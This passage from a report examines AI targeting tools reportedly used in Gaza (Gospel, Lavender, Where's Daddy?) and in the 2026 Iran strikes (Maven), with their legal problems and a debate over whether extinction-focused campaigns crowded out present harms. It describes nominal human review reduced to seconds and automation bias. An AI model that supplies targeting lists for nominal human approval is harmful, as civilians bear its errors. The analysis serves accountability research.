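While diplomats in Geneva argued over the definition of an autonomous weapon, several armies started using decision-support systems, which the experts' draft does not cover. The most detailed account of how an army used them comes from Gaza. Israel began bombing Gaza on 7 October 2023, after Hamas-led fighters attacked southern Israel, killed around 1,200 people and abducted about 240.

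### Who described the Israeli systems

Most of what the public knows comes from two investigations by the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. *'A mass assassination factory'* (November 2023) is based on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. *'Lavender'* (April 2024) is based on the accounts of six intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. Neither report names its sources.

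RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully check these accounts without access to the Israeli army's systems. But the accounts rest on more than the testimony of anonymous officers. The army has published articles about a tool closely resembling Gospel, the head of an intelligence unit wrote a book recommending a "target machine" much like Lavender, and one of his officers explained the method in a lecture. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch (2024) also found what looked like operational data in the source code of the army's evacuation website, apparently left there by mistake.

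### Gospel

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings to attack. The army confirmed on 2 November 2023 that it was using the system to produce targets "at a fast pace". According to the officers, the system processes more surveillance data than tens of thousands of analysts could read, and its recommended targets include the homes of suspected militants.

How the software uses data to identify a building is less clear. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, offers a plausible reconstruction. Suppose the army holds several reports on one militant, including satellite images, records of his phone and tips from informants. If the same address, often his family's home, keeps turning up, the software links it to him and suggests it to an analyst.

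A person then reviews the recommendation, though a former intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that this does not have to take long. The target file includes an estimate of how many civilians the attack will kill, and commanders set the number they will accept. Under an order called "Collateral Damage 5", officers could strike any target if the attack was expected to kill five civilians or fewer.

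Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war an AI system produced 100 a day. By the army's own count, it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, about 430 a day. In 2014 it attacked 100 to 125 a day, and intelligence sources said the air force ran out of targets of military value after three weeks. Software that keeps finding targets removes that limit on how long an army can go on bombing.

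It is harder to say how many of the 15,000 came from Gospel, because the army also changed what it was willing to hit. In the first five days, 1,329 of its 2,687 targets were "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings. The intelligence sources said the army bombed these partly to put pressure on Hamas through the civilian population. Commanders made that decision, and could have made it without AI.

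### Lavender

Lavender assigns scores to people. The officers said that before the war the army reserved the label "human target" for senior commanders, and an analyst had to gather evidence on each of them before a strike. After 7 October the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target, whatever his rank, although it did not know who most of the junior members were.

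The software looks for traits shared by people whom Israeli intelligence already believes to be militants, then searches for those traits among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. The book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples: being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, or moving house often. Lavender reportedly rates almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant, and officers choose the rating above which a person becomes a potential target.

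Human Rights Watch identified the technique in the lecture as "positive unlabeled learning", and believes the tool described was either Lavender or a closely related one. Engineers use this technique when they have examples of what they are looking for but no confirmed counterexamples. A bank, for instance, may have a list of proven frauds and millions of other transactions that nobody has examined. In Gaza the army had a list of suspected militants and a large population whose status it had mostly not checked. If the list of suspected militants is wrong, the software learns the wrong traits. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the list included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants, and that this made the software more likely to pick out civilians.

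About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's names and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without checking the underlying intelligence or why the software had chosen a person. For junior suspects, officers only had to check that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. A senior officer, called B. in the magazine, said that he spent about 20 seconds on each name and had "zero added value as a human". He still had to consider afterward how many civilians the strike might kill.

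Some of the mistakes were predictable. Lavender flagged relatives of militants, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, people who had acquired a militant's old phone, and police officers and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants. Checking for a male voice would not reveal that a man was carrying his brother's phone.

B. also described commanders shouting for more targets. He said that when the list ran short, officers lowered the threshold and the software produced more names. He still preferred the software to a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, because "the machine did it coldly". This is a real argument for such software, since soldiers acting out of grief or anger also kill civilians, but when officers lower the threshold under pressure, some of that anger again affects who is targeted.

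### Where's Daddy?

Officers use the third system, Where's Daddy?, to decide when to strike. An officer enters a name from Lavender's list, and the system tracks the person's phone and sends an alert when he enters his family home. The officer then marks the house for bombing, and the air force attacks it. The officers said that the army chose homes because people were easiest to find there, usually at night and with their families.

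The first lists reportedly held several thousand names, including Hamas's special forces and everyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. One source said he once added about 1,200 more names on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had dropped. Three sources said the army used only unguided bombs on junior suspects, to save expensive bombs, and that the unguided bombs usually brought down the whole house.

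Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool that works this way, but confirmed no other technical details. Its researchers doubt that a phone's location is good enough evidence for an attack. Networks fail in a war, people lend and lose their phones, and triangulation from cell towers gives only an approximate position. According to +972 Magazine, the army sometimes bombed a house when the target was not inside, because nobody had checked again before the strike.

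The sources disagree about how long this lasted. One officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. Others said that Lavender's lists received general approval about two weeks into the war, and one described tens of thousands of names going into the tracking systems a few weeks later. The number of deaths that followed from Lavender's ratings depends heavily on which account is right.

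### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military rejects much of this. Its full answer, published as The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army may attack. The military denies using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It says that analysts must examine each target independently, that commanders assess the expected civilian harm of each strike, and that the clear majority of its munitions are precision-guided. It also blames Hamas for placing fighters and equipment among civilians. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine partly agreed with that last point.

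The military's denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture in Tel Aviv by an officer known as Colonel Yoav, who ran Unit 8200's centre for data science and AI. He described software that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants, and said that officers then set a threshold and people make the final decisions. The military may mean that a ranking is only a lead for an analyst, but most people would use the word "prediction" for a score of how likely a man is to be a militant.

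The two sides may be talking about different things when they describe the checks, since the military's reply sets out what its directives require and the officers described what they did. Elliott noticed that the military had not explicitly denied the 20 seconds. He suggests that engineers designed the tools to help analysts, and that officers began to treat the suggestions as approvals in the furious first weeks. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, describe how the process should work: the software does only preliminary sorting, then senior intelligence officers and legal advisers review the results and sometimes reject them.

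Elliott also tried to test the Israeli account against the pace of the bombing. The air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He guessed that about ten military lawyers were on duty at a time and found a diligent review implausible at that rate. Cox, a former military lawyer, objected beneath the article that lawyers need not see every target file and that Elliott trusted unnamed sources too readily.

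Cox is right that the number of lawyers proves little. Ten lawyers handling 36 targets an hour would have nearly 17 minutes for each, which is short but much longer than 20 seconds. Those first 100 hours also came before the date the officers give for the army's approval of Lavender's lists. The calculation therefore supports the claim that the army was in a great hurry, but it is not evidence of how officers used Lavender. The six officers remain the main source on that.

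### What the figures amount to

Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. Ten officers on eight-hour shifts could finish in less than three days. If 10% of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

Both results are uncertain. The figure of 37,000 is a peak, and B. said the number changed all the time with the threshold. The figure of 20 seconds comes from his description of his own work on junior suspects. Nobody has published how many of the listed people the army attacked, so the figure of 3,700 is not a count of deaths.

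The error rate is the weakest of the three. If the sample contained 300 names, the true rate could, by chance alone, be anywhere from about 7% to 13%, or between 2,500 and 5,000 people. The rate would probably also rise whenever officers lowered the threshold, because the people added resembled known militants less closely. The intelligence staff checked the sample by comparing the software's results with their own judgement, so any mistake they shared with the software would have counted as a success.

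It is also unclear what counted as an error. +972 Magazine describes the test in one place as whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, and in another as whether he belonged to its military wing. Hamas governed Gaza and employed many civilians, so a ministry clerk might pass the first test even though he would not be a lawful target.

No one has published an error rate for the older method, in which analysts built each case by hand, so we can't tell whether Lavender, with its reported 10% error rate, made mistakes more often than people did. But at the same error rate, a longer list contains more wrong names. A 10% rate means five wrong names on a list of 50 and 3,700 on a list of 37,000.

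The army could apparently have spent longer reviewing each name. Kochavi said that its targeting division had hundreds of officers and soldiers. At ten minutes a name, a hundred analysts could have reviewed the whole list in eight days, or about 6,200 hours of work in total. Ten minutes may be too little to establish that a man is a fighter, but it would be enough to notice that he works for the civil defence.

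Civilians were also in danger when Lavender identified a man correctly. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. A strike within those limits could kill a whole family. People chose the limits, the unguided bombs and the practice of attacking homes, and the software supplied enough targets to apply those choices thousands of times. Better software would have produced fewer wrong names but would not have made those choices less deadly.

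### Why campaigners cite software that is not a weapon

Gospel and Lavender only make recommendations, and Where's Daddy? only sends alerts. A person decides on each attack and others carry it out, so under most definitions the tools are decision-support systems. Human Rights Watch states that they are not autonomous weapons.

Campaigners cite the tools anyway, because they see the same dangers in them as in autonomous weapons. An officer cannot tell why Lavender gave a man a high score, just as a soldier may not know why a drone chose one vehicle over another. Automation bias can affect the users of both, especially when they are tired and under pressure. The objection about digital dehumanisation also applies, since Lavender reduces a man to a score before anyone decides whether to kill him.

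Lavender also weakens the common reassurance that a human will always make the final decision when militaries use AI. If B.'s account is right, a human did make that decision, but the approval meant very little. When the story broke, Fortune (2024) observed that most coverage of military AI had for years focused on weapons like those in the *Terminator* films.

### The legal concerns

The laws of war apply to what an army does with the results of such software, but they do not forbid using it. Three of their rules matter most.

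Under the rule of distinction, an army must presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Human Rights Watch argues that Lavender reverses this presumption, because it casts suspicion on people for legal habits such as changing phones. The law does not state how certain an attacker must be, so a 90% success rate is not automatically lawful or unlawful. But an officer who knows that one name in ten is wrong, and has the means to look further, can hardly claim to have no doubt.

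The rule of proportionality forbids excessive harm to civilians. An army may sometimes attack a fighter in his home, but it has to weigh each case, which it would not be doing if it applied a standing allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for any junior militant. An American general, Peter Gersten, told a defence magazine in 2021 that the usual allowance for a low-level commander in the war against Islamic State was zero. The Israeli military denies using blanket allowances. If the officers are right, the allowance may be the clearest violation they described, but it has little to do with AI, since an army could apply the same allowance to a handwritten list.

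The principle of precaution requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. The army tracked more than a million phones to estimate how many people had left each of 620 blocks of Gaza. Electricity was scarce and the bombing had wrecked much of the phone network, so a block full of people with dead batteries might have looked empty. The data Human Rights Watch found also included population figures that matched a ten-year-old census, though the researchers could not confirm how the army used them.

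What is feasible depends on the circumstances, and an army under fire has less time to check. Human Rights Watch argues in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that a military cannot use time pressure as an excuse if it created that pressure by choosing a faster method. This seems right for planned attacks on homes, where no soldier's life depended on bombing within the minute, but it is less convincing for a missile crew that has just come under attack.

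### The American strikes on Iran

Israel, Russia and Ukraine had built AI into their military operations before 2026, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes. The United States used AI on a very large scale in the air campaign that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to the White House, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

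Senior officials said they relied on the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, explains how it works. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. A commander can ask for a list of targets of a certain kind, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. The system then suggests which unit should attack, from which direction and with which munitions. After the strike, it reviews damage reports and produces a new list within minutes. Maven had included Claude, Anthropic's language model, since late 2024.

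Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and President Trump had told federal agencies to stop doing business with the company. According to Fortune (2026), the military still used Anthropic's model Claude in the attack. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic and turned to other companies, including OpenAI. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons did not prevent this use, because Maven, like Lavender, leaves the formal decision to a person.

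The worst known error came on the first day of the Iran war, when an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iran says that at least 168 people died, most of them schoolgirls, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). The site had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had long since become a school.

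It is unclear whether AI contributed. Klare reports a preliminary military assessment that the site had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and blamed "human error in wartime". The two explanations are compatible. An old map can mislead a planner who doesn't use AI, but software that uses the map can add the site by mistake to a list of thousands of targets, which leaves a reviewer less time to notice the error. Investigators would need to establish who looked at the site before the strike, and for how long.

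There is less public evidence about how humans reviewed targets in Iran than in Gaza. Officials have praised Maven's speed and said that humans check every target, but no group of American officers has described the checks from the inside, as the six Israelis did. Critics who attribute civilian deaths in Iran to excessive trust in AI may be right, but so far they are mostly inferring this from the pace of the strikes.

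### Libya and Ukraine

A human approved the strikes in Gaza and Iran, at least formally. Evidence that a weapon has chosen and attacked people entirely by itself is much weaker.

The best-known case is from Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued retreating fighters in 2020 with drones, including the Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM. The panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon and wrote that its operators could program it to attack without a data link. The panel did not show that any Kargu-2 had attacked in autonomous mode or killed anybody, though many newspapers took the report to describe the first time a robot had hunted people down on its own. STM's chief executive said that the drone cannot attack unless an operator presses a button. Human Rights Watch, which would have good reason to cite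 a confirmed case, still writes only that the weapon was "reportedly" used there.

Both sides in Ukraine jam each other's radio links, which gives them strong military reasons to make weapons autonomous. The journalist David Hambling reported in Forbes in October 2023 that the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, was finding and attacking Russian forces without human oversight. His account relied largely on the drone's developer, which has a commercial interest in making its weapons sound advanced. Human Rights Watch lists the Saker Scout as an autonomous weapon, along with Russia's Lancet and Israel's Harpy, but the listing describes the type of weapon and does not document particular attacks.

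With much of the AI on Ukrainian drones, a pilot chooses a vehicle on a screen, and the software only steers the drone over the last stretch if jamming cuts the connection. Because a person selected the target, the drone falls outside the definition. A software change might let the same hardware search for its own target, and the wreckage would look the same. An investigator would probably need the drone's logs or its crew's testimony to prove that an attack was autonomous.

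Some autonomous attacks have probably taken place in Ukraine, given the developer's account and the pressure from jamming. Attacks on equipment are more plausible than attacks on individual people. The Harpy, which Israel developed decades ago, flies over an area and dives at any radar it detects, which is far easier than telling a soldier from a farmer.

### The appeals of June 2026

By the summer of 2026 several campaign groups had stopped waiting for a treaty that would cover only autonomous weapons. The *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, written by the digital rights group Access Now and Amnesty International, appeared on 15 June. Its signatories ask states to halt the use of AI tools in military targeting and to disclose how they use AI in war. They ask companies to stop supplying targeting software to armed forces and to refuse contracts with militaries that may be violating international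 law. JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* initially reported more than 200 signatories. The final list has 137 organisations, including Stop Killer Robots, and 165 individuals. Dozens of the individuals work for Google or its laboratory Google DeepMind, and several work for OpenAI.

The signatories argue that a "human in the loop" would not solve the problem, because these systems work so fast that the human becomes a rubber stamp, and no technical safeguard can currently prevent this. B.'s description of his work supports this argument. But it is one officer's account of a period when the army had reportedly dropped its other checks, and it does not show that a slower procedure with the same software would fail.

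In a June briefing for the UN's informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva that month, Human Rights Watch, with Stop Killer Robots, asks for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". Before it was lifted, armies would have to use reliable, lawfully gathered data, keep the speed and number of decisions within what a person can mentally handle, and be able to explain and trace the system's results. The condition on speed directly addresses the 20-second review, but Human Rights Watch does not propose a minimum review time.

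A complete halt would also have drawbacks. The same kind of software that lists targets could compare an old map with recent satellite images and warn a planner that a former barracks now has a playground. The joint statement is a call for states to stop using AI in targeting altogether, which would seem to rule out this use. The moratorium might allow it, because the warning would not be used as the basis for an attack.

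## The case that catastrophe campaigns pushed present harms aside

Amnesty International, which helped write the June 2026 appeal against AI targeting, had complained since 2023 that governments were worrying about the wrong danger. This is the displacement claim, which holds that attention to a future AI catastrophe takes attention, money or law-making away from the harm AI is already doing. Critics have made at least four versions of it. Some say that talk of extinction takes up public attention, and others say that it uses up money and lawmakers' time. A third group says that it lets companies look responsible while armies use their products. The least familiar version, which comes from safety engineering, is that talk of extinction has lowered the standard of safety for military software.

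Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the distraction argument from articles and blog posts. They asked whether each supposed effect happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms. They found the argument largely unsupported, though they allowed for some distraction. Their questions are useful even though the paper is partly a reply from the side being criticized, since Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute.

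### Public attention

Joy Buolamwini, an American computer scientist who studies errors in facial recognition, made an early and unusually practical version of the case in *Unmasking AI* (2023). She objected to putting hypothetical extinction ahead of existing harm, and pointed governments worried about deadly AI to the protections that Stop Killer Robots was already seeking, which people can support without believing in rogue machines. Swoboda and colleagues criticize her for moving between lethal weapons, other fatal outcomes and "structural violence" without distinguishing them. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't affect her advice to governments, which was about weapons.

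In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues wrote that autonomous weapons had lately received little attention compared with superintelligence, although their danger depends on fewer assumptions about future technology. They grant for argument's sake that the weapons will kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. But a government that sends machines loses fewer of its own people, so it faces less opposition at home and may start wars it would otherwise have avoided. If the weapons halved the deaths in each war but tripled the number of wars, total deaths would rise by half.

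But they did not measure attention, and their remedy differs from the campaign's. They thought that ideally nobody would develop such weapons, but that the time for discussing a full ban was passing because the major powers had already committed themselves. They asked instead for openness about how autonomous each weapon is, and for armies to keep a significant number of people on the battlefield.

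The reports about Lavender gave critics a much more concrete example. Jacobin's *Israel's War Crimes in Gaza Show the Real Danger of AI*, from July 2024, argued that the most pressing danger is people using AI to commit atrocities, and that machines taking over is science fiction. Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, written by human rights advocates, also cited Gaza. It complained that the debate had moved from real-world harm to "so-called 'existential risk'", but attributed the shift to public interest in generative AI. If that is right, excitement about ChatGPT did much to push present harms aside, and the campaigners' letters were partly a result of the same excitement.

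In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema in 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that fear of extinction can crowd out concern about AI's present harms. They are AI researchers, three at universities in Montreal and one a vice president at Google. To the objection that people can worry about both, they answer that attention is finite and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a frightening enough subject can displace others. They don't think work on present harms gets in the way of preventing extinction.

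This version of the claim depends on attention being scarce. Attention is plainly scarce on a single newspaper page or in a single committee hearing, but the total can grow over several years. Richards and colleagues concede that talk of rogue AI has drawn policymakers' attention to AI safety. A small example of growth is the informal exchange on military AI that the UN held in Geneva in June 2026. According to Opinio Juris' *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (2026), the exchange was meant to complement the talks on autonomous weapons, and those talks went on as before. Attention can still be scarce for a small country, which may have only one disarmament diplomat in Geneva, who has to choose which documents to read.

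Even if attention shifted from present harms to catastrophe, the critics would also have to show that catastrophe is the less important subject. If the risk of catastrophe is high, some loss of attention to other subjects might be justified.

### Money and law-making time

Richards and colleagues make the same argument about resources. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. They compare extinction by AI with an asteroid strike, which could also end civilisation. Governments spend relatively little on that risk because it is unlikely and climate change is more urgent. They say that multiplying a tiny probability by an infinite loss would make any imaginable doomsday outrank every ordinary problem.

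Their argument depends heavily on how likely an AI catastrophe is. A government that put the chance of one this century at one in a million could reasonably treat it like the asteroid, but not at one in twenty. Richards and colleagues think the chance is very low because a hostile AI would first need fully automated mines, power plants and chip factories, and people would notice these being built. But they write that if governments were building autonomous weapons capable of mass destruction, "we should indeed be ringing alarm bells", and add that such weapons would be dangerous with or without superintelligence.

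A related criticism is that laws written for future catastrophe fit present harms badly, however much time lawmakers have. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that worry about AI helping someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons had "occluded" discussion of how militaries already use AI for surveillance and targeting. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, and Whittaker runs the messaging service Signal. Their main example is President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data.

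By a rough calculation, software like Lavender falls far below such a threshold. Scoring 2.3 million people on a thousand traits each takes about 2.3 billion multiplications. Even if training repeated that work a million times, the threshold would be more than 40 billion times higher than the total. Lavender may work quite differently, but that is very unlikely to close so large a gap.

This criticism does not depend on there being a fixed amount of attention, and it would hold even if the catastrophic risk were real, because a rule that suits one danger can be useless against another. But a reporting rule for very large models does not stop anyone from passing a separate law on targeting. The remedy that Khlaaf and colleagues propose has a similar gap. They want developers to remove personal data from the training data for commercial models, and suggest that militaries may have to keep their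 AI separate from such models altogether. As they acknowledge, Lavender is not a model of that kind. It used surveillance that the Israeli army had gathered itself.

In November 2023 the British government brought ministers and technology executives to a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 governments signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. In PoliticsHome's *AI Summit’s Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*, David Nolan and Hajira Maryam of Amnesty complained that a "Terminator-style rise of machines" had set the agenda. Most of the guests came from a narrow part of the AI industry. A few civil society groups received late invitations, none of them human rights groups. Nolan and Maryam worried that Britain's new AI Safety Institute would have the same priorities. They also accused Britain and the United States of weakening a European human rights treaty on AI,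 then still under negotiation, with exceptions for private companies and national security.

The complaint about the guest list is the strongest part of this argument, because people who were not invited could not put their subjects on the agenda. But Nolan and Maryam mostly wanted governments to discuss harms from welfare systems and facial recognition. They did not mention autonomous weapons or Gaza, where the war was less than a month old. Their article is therefore evidence that the summit neglected human rights, but not that anyone had been about to discuss weapons there.

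A later summit makes it harder to blame talk of extinction for pushing present harms aside. In February 2025 France held an AI Action Summit in Paris, with ethical innovation as its theme, where the American vice president, JD Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Taysir Mathlouthi of 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, protested in Middle East Eye's *AI-fuelled warfare is the terrifying reality* (2025) that the agenda contained no meaningful discussion of military AI. Civil society groups again struggled to get in. Human rights groups thus complained of exclusion both from the earlier summit, which was known for its attention to catastrophe, and from this one, which had largely moved on from that subject.

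Governments have their own reasons to keep war off summit agendas. The advocates in Just Security attribute the broad exemptions in recent AI laws partly to national security and to a sense that widespread use of AI is inevitable. If they are right, the exemptions would probably exist even if catastrophe campaigners had stayed silent. Two summits with different hosts cannot settle the matter, but they suggest that the critics put too much weight on the campaigns as a cause.

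### How companies look

The argument about companies sharpened in 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Khlaaf called the company's position "safety theater". She argues that automation bias makes the difference between an autonomous weapon and a decision-support system superficial in practice. She says that if Anthropic thinks its models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they are also too unreliable for targeting advice.

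That inference holds only if the human adds very little. People often use unreliable tools safely, for instance by checking a machine translation against the original. One Israeli officer said he spent 20 seconds on each name. At that pace, an unreliable adviser is nearly as dangerous as an unreliable weapon, but it might not be if the officer had an hour and access to the underlying intelligence. Khlaaf also says that generative models are often only about 50% accurate and are unlikely to solve tasks unlike those in their training data. The second claim is out of date, since such models now solve research problems that no one had been able to solve. The accuracy figure depends on the test, and scores in mathematics or trivia don't show how often a model will mistake a school for a barracks.

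Company promises can also leave out most of the people at risk. Irion points out in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans* that a limit on domestic surveillance does not protect people in other countries. That leaves out people in Gaza and Iran, for example.

The June 2026 appeal, Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), went further. It names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the companies supplying the American military. Its signatories object that guardrails built into models and a "human in the loop" make it seem normal to use AI in decisions about killing. They also doubt that a company keeps much control once it has signed a contract, citing Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Marwa Fatafta of Access Now called technology companies "the new arms dealers". Amnesty had written to OpenAI and Anthropic about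 their human rights policies on military use, and only OpenAI had replied by the time of publication.

This criticism does not assume that attention to one harm must reduce attention to another. It would also hold if superintelligence really were about to escape human control, because a company can be right about extinction and still sell software that helps to kill the wrong people. It is therefore the most robust of the criticisms, at least as a criticism of companies.

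The catastrophe campaigns' role in the silence about military AI is less clear. In Current Affairs' *“AI Ethics” Discourse Ignores Its Deadliest Use*, an AI researcher argues that stories about rogue superintelligence make a company's products sound immensely powerful and its staff look like their responsible guardians. The "bad actors" in these stories, the researcher writes, are individuals who want to use chatbots to build a bioweapon, and never the US Department of Defense, although it spends more on AI weapons than anyone else. The researcher also suspects that people keep quiet because the department funds a great deal of AI research at universities. But if that funding explains the silence, researchers would have kept quiet about war even if no one had been talking about extinction.

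The heads of the leading laboratories probably gained some credit with little effort by signing the 2023 statement on extinction. Swoboda and colleagues reply that industries under suspicion usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco companies did, and that frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation. This reply is stronger for the later campaigns, because few executives would use as cover a demand that governments prohibit what they are trying to build.

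"Safety theater" also seems too harsh a term for Anthropic's refusal, which lost the company its business with the Pentagon. The dispute also brought autonomous weapons before Congress, where Senator Adam Schiff proposed writing Anthropic's limits into law. Khlaaf could answer that such a law, like Anthropic's limits, would still allow targeting software as long as somebody pressed a button.

### A lower standard of safety

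Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, start from an older meaning of "safety". During the Cold War, the American engineer Chauncey Starr developed a way to decide whether a nuclear plant was safe enough. Society, through its elected representatives and regulators, decides how much risk to accept. Starr suggested a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers must then produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a specific system stays within the limit when used for a specific purpose and in a specific place.

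Engineers often express such limits as safety integrity levels, which state how often a protective system may fail when needed. The last column of the table applies these levels, very loosely, to the 37,000 names that Lavender's list reportedly contained at its peak.

| Safety integrity level | Permitted failures | Equivalent errors in 37,000 names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 1% to 10% | 370 to 3,700 |
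| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 37 to 370 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | about 4 to 37 |
| 4 (highest) | 0.001% to 0.01% | fewer than 4 |

Lavender's reported error rate of 10% would only just reach the lowest level, though the comparison is imperfect because software mistaking a clerk for a fighter is a different kind of failure from a valve sticking. Nobody outside the Israeli army had any say in whether 10% was acceptable.

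Khlaaf and West accuse AI laboratories of "safety revisionism", meaning that they have kept this method's vocabulary but replaced the method with something much vaguer. A laboratory typically tests whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build a weapon of mass destruction or undermining its developers' controls. The laboratory may call the resulting argument a safety case, but the argument doesn't specify an acceptable number of deaths or a particular use. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and would not approve "vehicles" in general. A model could pass every test for catastrophic capabilities and still be very bad at translating intercepted Arabic phone calls, one of the uses in Gaza that Khlaaf and West describe.

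They say the looser approach has already reached the Pentagon. Its Task Force Lima, which was meant to work out how to evaluate such models for defence, adopted the laboratories' style of capability testing and ended with a new unit for rapid experimentation. They blame "existential" fears and talk of an arms race with China, which together make speed seem more important than reliability. The AI Now Institute adds that officials excuse the known faults of today's systems by pointing to abilities that future ones may have. It wants a moratorium on military AI until there is rigorous evidence that the systems are safe.

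Much of this argument is persuasive on engineering grounds. Tests for catastrophic capabilities were never designed to show that a model can tell a combatant from a civilian, and an official who treats them as evidence of that is making a serious mistake. The argument also doesn't depend on the claim that attention to catastrophic risks takes attention away from present harms. It becomes stronger if loss of control is a real danger, because an army that accepts untested software in its targeting will probably accept it elsewhere too.

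The historical part of Khlaaf and West's argument is weaker. They treat AI laboratories and safety organisations largely as one group, although the two often want opposite things. Anthropic's chief executive has argued in a newspaper for keeping America's lead over China, while the open letter of March 2023 asked every laboratory to pause. Militaries also have many reasons of their own to hurry. According to an article in Just Security, a panel at a 2026 summit on military AI recommended shortening procurement so that states would not fall behind. The article's objection, that the slow procedures exist partly to check that equipment works, is close to Khlaaf and West's. But the reason for haste was to keep pace with AI development, and the article's passage on the panel does not mention extinction.

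### Few critics have taken on the Global Call

Most of these criticisms predate the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which appeared in September 2025, and few critics have since directly accused it of pushing present harms aside. Its critics mostly complained that it was vague. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* made fun of experts who could not agree on how to regulate AI and so proposed agreeing on a few extreme examples. The American government objected to any international control. Some people who fear extinction were disappointed that the Call did not mention it.

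That omission probably explains much of the critics' silence. The opening text of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists mass unemployment and "systematic human rights violations" among the dangers, alongside engineered pandemics. This makes it harder to accuse the organisers of ignoring present harms.

Rights groups were also using the phrase "red lines" before the Call. ARTICLE 19's *AI red lines* (2024) used it for bans on technologies that do not meet human rights standards. In July 2026, *Drawing the Line*, from the rights group Global Partners Digital, asked governments for red lines against biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and manipulative systems. It reserves red lines for harms that no safeguard could remove, but its list does not include weapons. Human Rights Watch has suggested that states discuss red lines on the use of AI in conflict. These groups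 seem to have chosen to add their own concerns to the list of red lines rather than criticize it.

### The campaigners' reply

Campaigners against catastrophe answer that many of them support a treaty on autonomous weapons. Stuart Russell signed the superintelligence statement, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite him among those calling for a ban or treaty on autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned on both issues. In CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, Gabriel Wang of AI4NGO, which helps civil society groups use AI, presents the Global Call's red lines on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance as part of the same effort as stopping AI from improving itself without permission.

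This is a good answer to the charge of indifference. The researcher in Current Affairs was too sweeping in writing that the movement makes "essentially no mention" of military AI, and so was the AI Now Institute in calling the AI safety conversation "silent" on it.

This reply answers the argument about scarce resources less well, because people can sincerely support a treaty and still spend nearly all their time on something else. Two of the Global Call's organisers, for instance, left autonomous weapons off their list of priorities two months before the Geneva conference of November 2026. The reply also barely addresses the critics' main example, because neither the Global Call's list nor the treaty that Buolamwini recommended deals specifically with targeting software like Lavender.

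## The case that a weapons treaty would prepare the way for limits on advanced AI

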